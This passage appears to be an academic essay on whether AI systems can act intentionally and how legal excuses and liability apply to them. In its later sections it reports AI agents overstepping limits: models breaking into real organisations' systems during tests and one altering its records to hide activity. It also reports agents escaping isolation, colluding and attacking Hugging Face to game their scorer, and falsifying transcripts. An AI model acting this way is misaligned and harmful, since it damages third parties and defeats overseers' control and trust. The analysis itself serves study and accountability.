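A quotient near 1 is evidence that the car intends the collision, provided the car has enough agency for its choices to matter. To judge a whole sequence of events, the investigator averages the quotients, giving more weight to moments when the car had more agency.

Cano Córdoba tested this in a simulation with about 120,000 states. In the simulation, a car hits a pedestrian at a crossing where a parked truck blocks its view and a puddle makes the road slippery. He had programmed the car to reach the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. He required an average agency of at least 0.5, and took a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it.

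The evidence from the original crash was inconclusive. The quotient was 0.73, but the agency was only 0.18, because by then the car could do little to change the result. The program then generated variations that changed how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was, or whether the truck was there. With the original and 20 variations, the quotient was 0.84 and the agency 0.50, so the method correctly found evidence of intention.

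This is a small success, since the agency only just reached a threshold that Cano Córdoba calls reasonable but arbitrary, and he wrote both the car's program and the crash to illustrate the method. He claims only that an agent "shows evidence" of intending something, because a system acting at random could behave the same way by chance.

More seriously, the quotient does not distinguish an aim from a side effect. Suppose a delivery car can take only two roads and its only goal is to arrive quickly. The fast road is worth 10 to it and carries a 0.8 chance of hitting someone, while the slow road is worth 6 and carries a 0.1 chance. The car takes the fast road. Its probability of a collision is the highest available, so its quotient is 1, and its agency is 0.7. Under the simulation's thresholds, these values are evidence that the car intends to hit someone. Under Ward and colleagues' definition,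 it does not, because the fast road would still be worth 10 and the slow road 6 if a collision were certain on either.

Cano Córdoba lets investigators restrict the policies they compare, so they could leave out any that arrive later. But then only the fast road remains, the agency falls to zero, and the method yields no result for this car. The quotient may match the ordinary meaning of "intentionally" in this case, if people judge the car as they judge Knobe's chairman. But it would be just as high if the fast road led to an accidental benefit, which most people would not call intentional.

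The thesis also defines commitment, which is closer to Bratman's idea of a plan. An agent is committed to a goal if, from some point onwards, its quotient stays high whenever the goal is still feasible and not yet practically certain. A system can therefore give up on a hopeless goal and still count as committed. But meeting this definition shows only that the system's behaviour persists. Bratman's planner also refuses invitations that conflict with her trip and works out how to get there, and a system could have a steady quotient without doing either.

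### A score out of four

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, measure something more general. They want to know how far a system functions like an intentional actor, so that its owners can decide how closely to supervise it. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives a system between 0 and 4 on each of five dimensions:

- purpose, or behaviour organised around a stable objective
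- foresight of later consequences
- volition, which here means starting things that nobody prompted
- temporal commitment, or persistence over time and through interruptions
- coherence between means and ends

The overall score is the average. A score below 1 puts the system at level 0, and a score of 3.6 or more puts it at level 4. For example, the paper gives a score of about 3 to a hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts, revises clauses without being told to and suggests negotiating positions. That places it at level 3, where the paper suggests requiring a lawyer to approve important clauses.

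The paper reports no measurements of real systems. Chiappetta and Mahari describe the test as a proposal and say that researchers still have to design tasks for each field, find out whether different raters agree, and guard against systems that behave differently when evaluated. They also treat the dimensions as things engineers can adjust, for example by shortening a system's memory to reduce its temporal commitment. This fits the element view, because something engineers can adjust is more than the absence of an excuse.

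The average is harder to defend. A system that scores 4 for everything except volition, where it scores 0, averages 3.2 and reaches level 3, even though it never acts unprompted. A supervisor would surely want to know which score was 0. The test also does not show whether a system intended any particular result. The contract assistant might insert a damaging clause through a misreading and still be at level 3.

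### Belief-like and goal-like states

All these methods treat the system as something that has goals, and many also require it to represent its situation. Whether artificial systems really have such states is the subject of a separate dispute. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that some of them probably do. His argument about intentional agency, which he treats as one of three conditions for free will, can be set out like this:

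1. An intentional agent acts towards goals on the basis of states that represent how things are and states that represent how they should be.
2. If we can explain a system's behaviour well by attributing such states to it, and especially if we cannot manage without them, that is evidence that it has them.
3. We can explain some artificial systems well in this way, and other explanations of them are not practicable.
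4. Therefore, we have evidence that some artificial systems are intentional agents.

List adapts the second premise from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who sometimes suggests that being an agent just *is* being usefully predictable as one. For List, successful explanation is only an indicator of agency, as having a driving licence indicates that someone can drive. Whether the system is an agent therefore remains to be discovered, and he quotes Levinstein and Herrmann's remark that whether artificial systems have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter".

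Critics reply that a language model merely produces text that statistically fits its input, and point out that it may contradict itself when someone rephrases a question. Levinstein and Herrmann answer that a system trained to predict text might well develop beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world would help it predict. This explains why beliefs would be useful but does not show that any system has acquired them. List also cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models of the time encoded places and dates in ways that stayed stable when the wording changed. This is better evidence that the models had something like beliefs, but it does not show that they had goals or that these representations guided what they did.

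List's account of control suggests that a goal makes the difference to an act if the system would not have acted without the goal, and would still have acted with it in other similar circumstances. Contradictory answers are evidence that a model fails the second condition. If its apparent aim changes with each rewording of the prompt, it has no stable goal for us to cite. A model that pursues the same aim through many rewordings is more likely to meet the condition.

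The third premise is the weakest. List denies that we should treat a thermostat or a chess computer as a choosing agent, because we can explain each just as well mechanically. For a chess computer, we need only a rule that takes each position to the next move. But he concedes in a note that if we have to mention what the program is maximising to state the rule, we may not have eliminated its goals from the explanation. It is also unclear why the difficulty of a mechanical explanation should matter much. Whether an explanation is practicable depends on our computers and our patience, and building a faster computer doesn't change whether a system has goals. We have better grounds for attributing goals to a system the better those goals predict its behaviour in new cases, such as when somebody blocks its usual route. This makes the question more empirical than List's test does.

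### Goals set from outside

Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that artificial systems have no agency in any meaningful sense. Agency, he says, implies an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. In his view, artificial systems have their "intentions" set externally and behave deterministically, and any variation in their output comes from random numbers that developers built in.

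The claim about external goals seems to be the most important, but it would also rule out intentional actions by people whose goals come from others. A taxi driver intentionally drives to the destination the passenger chose. Lynch drove gunmen to a murder because they threatened him, but he still drove intentionally. Where a goal came from doesn't settle whether somebody is now acting on it.

Rehak could reply with a better argument, that the taxi driver has his own reason for adopting the passenger's goal, the fare, while the machine has nothing to gain. But the driver wants the fare because he wants to eat, and he did not choose to need food. If a goal is external whenever it comes from something other than the agent, humans may have no goals of their own either.

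The premise that people set a system's goals is also only partly true. The designers of the CoinRun agent rewarded it for getting the coin, and it learned to run to the end of the level. Their training gave it that goal, but they didn't choose the goal or know they had produced it.

Some of Rehak's other conditions belong to different questions. Intention does not require a moment of conscious decision, since Duff intends to help when he picks up an old man's shopping, though he is not aware of having decided anything. It does not require responsibility either, since a toddler can intentionally tip her porridge onto the floor. List replies to the objection from determinism that a system may have only one possible next step given the exact state of its circuits, but several given a description of its beliefs and goals. Even someone who finds this unconvincing would need to explain why determinism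 rules out intention in machines but not in people, if physical laws determine what people do.

The remaining claim is that artificial systems have no internal representation of their situation. If true, this would count heavily against their having intentions on any view where intention requires beliefs. Gurnee and Tegmark's methods can test claims of this kind, so Rehak and List's disagreement on this point is empirical.

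Enactivists, who ground agency in the organisation of living things, make a stricter version of the objection. Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that they require an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings, to regulate its exchanges with them, and to have norms that come from its own conditions of existence. Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions to current language models and conclude that they are not agents. A bacterium swims towards sugar because it would otherwise die, whereas a coffee-fetching robot resists being switched off only because it could not otherwise fetch the coffee.

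This is a real difference, but not obviously a difference in intention. A man who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends acts intentionally, and no norm of his own survival explains why. Enactivists can answer that he must be alive to have any aims, even if not every aim serves his life. Their conditions would then work like the rule that a sofa in Locke's room cannot stay there voluntarily. They limit what sort of thing can have intentions, but they do not distinguish what such a thing did intentionally from what it did by accident.

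### When the tests disagree

None of the three measurements uses the agent's knowledge of what it is doing and why, the element that Anscombe, Hampshire and Hart emphasised. One could test for this by asking a system what it is about to do and why, without letting it consult a record of its own behaviour. The answer would need checking, because a language model may have learned from human writing to give a sensible reason that played no part in producing the act. If an assistant reports that it is deleting files to free disk space, an engineer can free the space first and see whether it still deletes them.

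The table applies all four tests to the delivery car and to the thermostat.

| Test | What it looks for | Does the car intend the collision? | Does the thermostat intend to warm the room? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition | A reason for acting | No | Yes |
| Cano Córdoba's quotient | Steering towards a result | Yes | Yes |
| Chiappetta and Mahari's score | General capacity for organised action | No answer | No answer, but level 2 at most if it scores 0 for foresight and volition |
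| Self-knowledge | An answer that the system can give without observing itself | Depends on whether it can report its reasons | No |

The human cases suggested that "intention" names several related features rather than a single element. If so, more than one of the conflicting answers about the car could be right, and none of the tests need be faulty. The features are hard to separate in people, because an adult who steers towards something generally has a reason for doing so and can state it. Engineers can build systems that have one feature without the others, so the tests will disagree more often about such systems than about people.

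A system that fails one test may therefore still have intentions, and passing one does not show that it has everything we usually expect of someone who acts intentionally. The thermostat passes two of the tests, yet it has no plans, no foresight and nothing to report. Averaging the results in such a case would be misleading because it would hide which feature is missing. It is more informative to say, for example, that the delivery car steered into a collision it did not need for its purpose.

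Which feature matters depends on the purpose of the test. An engineer who wants to predict what a system will do needs to know its plans and how firmly it keeps to them. An investigator who wants to know whether a system entered a network in order to steal data needs a test of the system's reasons, like Ward and colleagues'. Applying a rule like the one in *Woollin*, which concerns foresight, requires a different test, one that shows whether the system predicted the result, regardless of whether the result served its goals.

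## Excuses applied to artificial systems

If "intentionally" meant only that a system did not act by accident, by mistake or under some other defeating condition, a thermostat would heat a room intentionally. When it turns on the heating in a cold room, nobody has threatened it, nothing has distracted it, and it has not confused the room with another one. This is a problem for the exclusion view of "intentional", whose holders may see no need to test for intention inside a system.

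An exclusion theorist might reply that thermostats do make mistakes. If someone puts a lamp next to the sensor, the thermostat leaves the heating off although the room is cold. But if this is a mistake, the thermostat makes no mistake when there is no lamp, and so it acts intentionally for most of the winter. If it is not a mistake, that must be because a thermostat doesn't take the room to be warm or cold, and so cannot be wrong about it. In that case, the idea of a mistake presupposes something that thermostats lack.

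### Who can have an excuse

The exclusion view therefore needs a prior condition on who can have an excuse at all. In his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment", P. F. Strawson drew a suitable distinction between two kinds of reason people have to stop resenting someone who hurt them. Sometimes they learn that he has an excuse, such as that he didn't mean to or that somebody pushed him. They then stop resenting the injury, but still regard him as someone they can argue with and expect goodwill from. If they learn instead that he is a small child or severely deluded, he has an exemption, and they tend to see him as someone to manage, treat or train. Strawson called this the objective attitude.

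With this distinction, the exclusion theorist can say that an act is intentional if the agent is the kind of being that can have excuses and no relevant excuse applies. This rules out the thermostat, but it also rules out the toddler with the porridge, who acts intentionally despite being exempt. The theorist therefore needs a lower threshold than Strawson's, one that includes any being that can be mistaken or distracted, whether or not we can hold it responsible.

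Whether the condition brings back a positive element depends on what makes a being meet it. That might be a status that other people confer. Fourie notes that newborn babies are legal persons although they cannot make contracts, and describes the philosopher Manuel Velasquez's similar view that intentions exist only in the minds of individual people, but lawmakers can declare that a company should be treated as if it had them. If a declaration were enough, no mental feature would be necessary. But then a legislature could make thermostats capable of intentional action by passing a law, even though the law would give us no new information about thermostats.

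Alternatively, the being must have certain capacities for "voluntary" and "intentional" to apply to what it does. List distinguishes a competent adult from a sleepwalker by three conditions: the adult has beliefs and goals, has more than one course of action open to her, and acts because of those beliefs and goals. If something like this determines which beings qualify, the exclusion view has a positive element, though it is a fact about the agent and not about the particular act.

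An exclusion theorist can accept this and say that we take the capacities for granted when we call someone's act intentional. That is reasonable for adult humans, since they nearly always have the capacities and usually the only question is whether there was an excuse. But people often disagree about whether an artificial system has them. An investigator who holds the exclusion view must therefore begin by looking for much the same evidence as one who holds the element view. She will also need that evidence later, because she cannot decide whether a system made a mistake without finding out what it took the facts to be.

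### Three break-ins

Applying excuses to artificial systems can be difficult. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three versions of the company's language model, Claude, broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and told it to break into another machine and retrieve secret information. The prompt also told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six.

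The table gives Anthropic's account of how each model regarded its targets, based on the reasoning the models wrote as they worked.

| Model | What it appeared to take its targets to be | What it did when there were signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Part of the exercise at first, but real by the end of every run | Continued, in two runs on the assumption that the real company must be part of the exercise |
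| Mythos 5 (one run) | Simulated, although it had noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if this was the real internet | Explained the signs away and continued |
| An internal research model (one run) | Simulated for most of the run | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic has since withdrawn part of this account. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* quotes the company as saying it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what Claude said it believed. Anthropic now identifies two faults in the models, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that favour what the model is already doing) and recklessness (persisting with a task even when this could cause harm). It bases this diagnosis partly on analysis of the model's internal activity and partly on resampling, in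 which researchers have a model continue again from a point in the transcript to see what else it might have done.

SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the first review also missed a batch of transcripts, which included a break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. We can say with some confidence that the three models' written reasoning mostly treated the targets as simulated, but we are much less certain that this reasoning explains what they did.

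### Which excuse fits

Suppose first that a model broke into a real company's machine but, through a **mistake of fact**, thought the machine was simulated. It broke into the machine intentionally but did not intentionally break into a real company, just as the guest who thought the glass was empty did not intentionally spill the wine. The best evidence for such a mistake is that the model changes course when it learns the truth. The research model did so, although Anthropic thinks it should have stopped sooner.

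Opus 4.7 did not change course, so a mistake about whether the company was real cannot explain the later part of its runs. In Aristotle's terms, it may have acted in ignorance without acting through ignorance. One could cite a different mistake as an excuse in two of the runs, where the model reasoned that the real company was part of the exercise. That mistake would be like that of a security consultant who breaks into a firm's network because he wrongly thinks the firm has agreed to it.

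Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It considered that it might be attacking real systems, and in its reasoning it described such an attack as "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the environment. If a person dismissed a correct suspicion on such poor grounds, her mistake might rule out an intention to harm anyone real, but it wouldn't rule out recklessness. This distinction fits Anthropic's revised diagnosis.

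Showing that a result was an **accident** requires evidence that the system neither aimed at it nor expected it. Mythos 5 released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company the model did not know existed. This is some evidence that it reached that company by accident. But the model then used what it had obtained from the company to get further into the company's systems, and this further access was not an accident. Anthropic and Irregular caused the misconfiguration by accident, but it doesn't follow that what the model did as a result was accidental.

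The models were also following an instruction to break into something. The evidence for this plea is the prompt's exact wording, which set no limits on where to look. But an instruction does not make an act unintentional, any more than the threat to Lynch did. It mainly shows where an aim came from, which is a reason to hold whoever gave it answerable. It is doubtful whether this instruction covered attacks on real companies, because the prompt also stated that the models could not reach any.

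**Lack of capacity** would be an exemption, not an excuse. To support it, researchers would have to show, across many varied tests, that a model could not tell real targets from simulated ones or could not act on the difference. The three incidents count against a general plea of incapacity, since Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real, and the research model recognised this and stopped. Anthropic had also left the models' safety training in place, although it had switched off the filters and monitoring it uses with released models. Opus 4.7 may have been unable to act on what it recognised, or it may have been less disposed to stop. Six runs are too few to tell which, and Anthropic points out that they were not a controlled comparison.

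Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, this time without a misconfiguration. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. Fourie reports that the model invented identities for itself and, when someone challenged it, altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. People seldom hide what they think they are allowed to do, so concealment is some evidence against a plea of mistake. It is weaker evidence here than it would be for a person, because a model that thinks it is playing an attacker might conceal its actions as part of the role.

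### What the Hugging Face agents knew

A plea of mistake does less to excuse the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research found in six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test that included some impossible tasks. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

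The investigators used an AI system to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several. The system classified 97 as interested in the program that would score their work, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. For about 60, the main motive was to understand the scoring so that they could cheat. Few seem to have had a definite plan, and METR describes many as only broadly hoping to find something useful. Still, the break-in was a means to what they wanted, so it was not a side effect.

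The agents mistakenly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have handed in answers they already had. This mistake helps to explain why they attacked Hugging Face, but it doesn't make the attack unintentional. A burglar who breaks into a house to steal jewels, not knowing that the owner has sold them, still breaks in intentionally.

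The agents also could not use the excuse that they were following instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. Of the 100 agents, 25 had received an assignment from another agent, which had no authority to give it. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and did not take part, which suggests that the others did not simply lack the capacity to refuse.

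The investigators did not check the classification of motives in detail, and they examined only 10 to 30 transcripts to see whether agents knew they were doing something unintended. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although METR found only small tests of this. Anthropic's warning that what an agent writes may not be what drives it also applies here. But these agents tried hard to disguise their actions and showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, which makes the reasoning somewhat better evidence than it would otherwise be.

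### Who has to prove what

Suppose one of the three organisations sues Anthropic for a wrong that requires intention, and Anthropic replies that Claude did not intend to break into a real company. If the evidence is evenly balanced, whichever side has the burden of proof on intention loses. A court could also take a middle course, as English courts do with automatism, and presume intention until Anthropic produced evidence of an excuse. The organisation would then have to answer that evidence.

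The burden of proof about intention is better assigned by who has the evidence than by what "intentional" means. The exclusion view can seem to support presuming intention, and the element view can seem to support putting the burden on whoever alleges it, but neither settles the question because meaning and proof are separate matters. Anthropic has the transcripts, the models and the means to run the tests again. The two organisations it had managed to reach when it published its July report had not noticed the break-ins.

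Outside investigators depend on the developer's cooperation. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models and could not question the internal model that played the largest part in the attack. It also agreed that OpenAI could redact its report, though it believes nothing important to its conclusions is missing. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees would have much the same access as its own risk assessors, and that METR could publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. These terms should make such investigations more reliable, but they give a claimant no right to the evidence, so there is a good case for requiring the developer to produce evidence of an excuse before it can rely on one.

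A model's own written account of its beliefs should not be enough to establish an excuse. It deserves the caution that Lord Denning showed in *Bratty* towards a defendant's claim that he had blacked out. If a court had decided a case on Anthropic's July account of what Claude believed, it would have relied on claims that the company withdrew within months.

The developer should also have to say which excuse it is making, as Hart said someone who attacks a contract must. An excuse that clears the system often raises a question about its maker. If the model made a mistake, we can ask who gave it the false information. If it was following an instruction, we can ask who wrote the instruction, and if it could not tell real targets from simulated ones, we can ask why anyone let it attack.

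### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would avoid most of these questions. They argue that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do, so people might escape liability by using a program wherever the law requires intention. To prevent this, they propose that courts presume AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. They also propose that where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and use a program should be liable if they fail to take reasonable care. If the law already holds humans to a stricter standard, as it does trustees and others who must put a client's interests first, that standard should also apply to the program's designers, maintainers and users.

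Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on why the law asks what a defendant had in mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man who sent threatening messages had some awareness that they were threatening, because a looser rule might frighten people out of lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no liberty to protect and that no rule will frighten it into silence. When a program makes up crimes and attributes them to a real person, they treat it as a defective product rather than a careless journalist, and would ask whether its designers took reasonable steps to prevent such errors.

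This works well for the July break-ins. A court would ask whether Anthropic and Irregular had taken reasonable care, and would not need to know what Claude believed. Anthropic has said that checking for internet access beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The presumption of intention is harder to defend. Contrary evidence can normally rebut a presumption, and Ayres and Balkin think programs have no intentions, so a developer could always rebut this one. They must mean that courts should treat programs as if they had intentions, whatever the facts. This is ascription of the kind Hart described, and it leaves open what "intentional" means. The rule is also very broad, because it covers foreseeable results, many of which are unlikely. The tort rule they cite as a model treats people as intending results they know to be certain or substantially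 certain. A company that releases a chatbot can foresee that it will sometimes defame someone, but it would be strange to say that the chatbot intends each error.

One might also object that the defendants would be people, who do have liberty to protect. A programmer who had only tested her program badly would have good reason to complain if she were convicted of a crime that normally requires purpose. The objection is strongest in criminal law, but Ayres and Balkin's main examples are defamation and copyright, where courts usually award damages. For copyright, they also suggest protecting companies that have taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk.

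A standard of reasonable care may also help claimants less than they hope. Ayres and Balkin mention a suit that Mark Walters, a radio host, brought against OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely stated that someone had accused him of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial. It held, among other things, that Walters had not shown negligence, and gave weight to the company's warnings and its efforts to reduce errors.

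Another objection is that there may be nobody to sue. Ayres and Balkin say that human beings are always the real parties in interest. But Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan argues that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in a position to bear responsibility. She points out that non-human legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can find, question and replace. The companies in the July case are known, but if somebody set an agent running anonymously, a court could not hold that person to a standard of reasonable care until someone found them. Making the agent a legal person would not help to find them, and Rajagopalan does not think that personhood is the answer.

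Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose an alternative that gives more weight to the system's behaviour. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies, and they list factors for deciding when courts should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They apply these factors to recent litigation, including wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider. Like Ayres and Balkin, they would not make the system a legal person. Unlike a test of the developer's care alone, their approach can distinguish the research model that stopped from Opus 4.7, which went on. But courts would again need evidence about the system that the developer holds.

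Some legislators have dealt with excuses and proof without defining intention for machines. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain, and the claimant must still prove whatever the claim requires. A European Union directive on defective products covers software sold from December 2026 and does not require claimants to prove fault. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, the court must presume that the product was defective. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help an organisation whose systems an AI agent had broken into.

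*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law. This makes it harder to avoid the question of what a system intends, because some acts, such as buying fertiliser, are crimes only if the buyer has a further intention, such as making a bomb. A developer whose agent orders farm supplies would have to decide what would count as the agent having that intention, and a rule requiring the developer to take reasonable care does not settle this.
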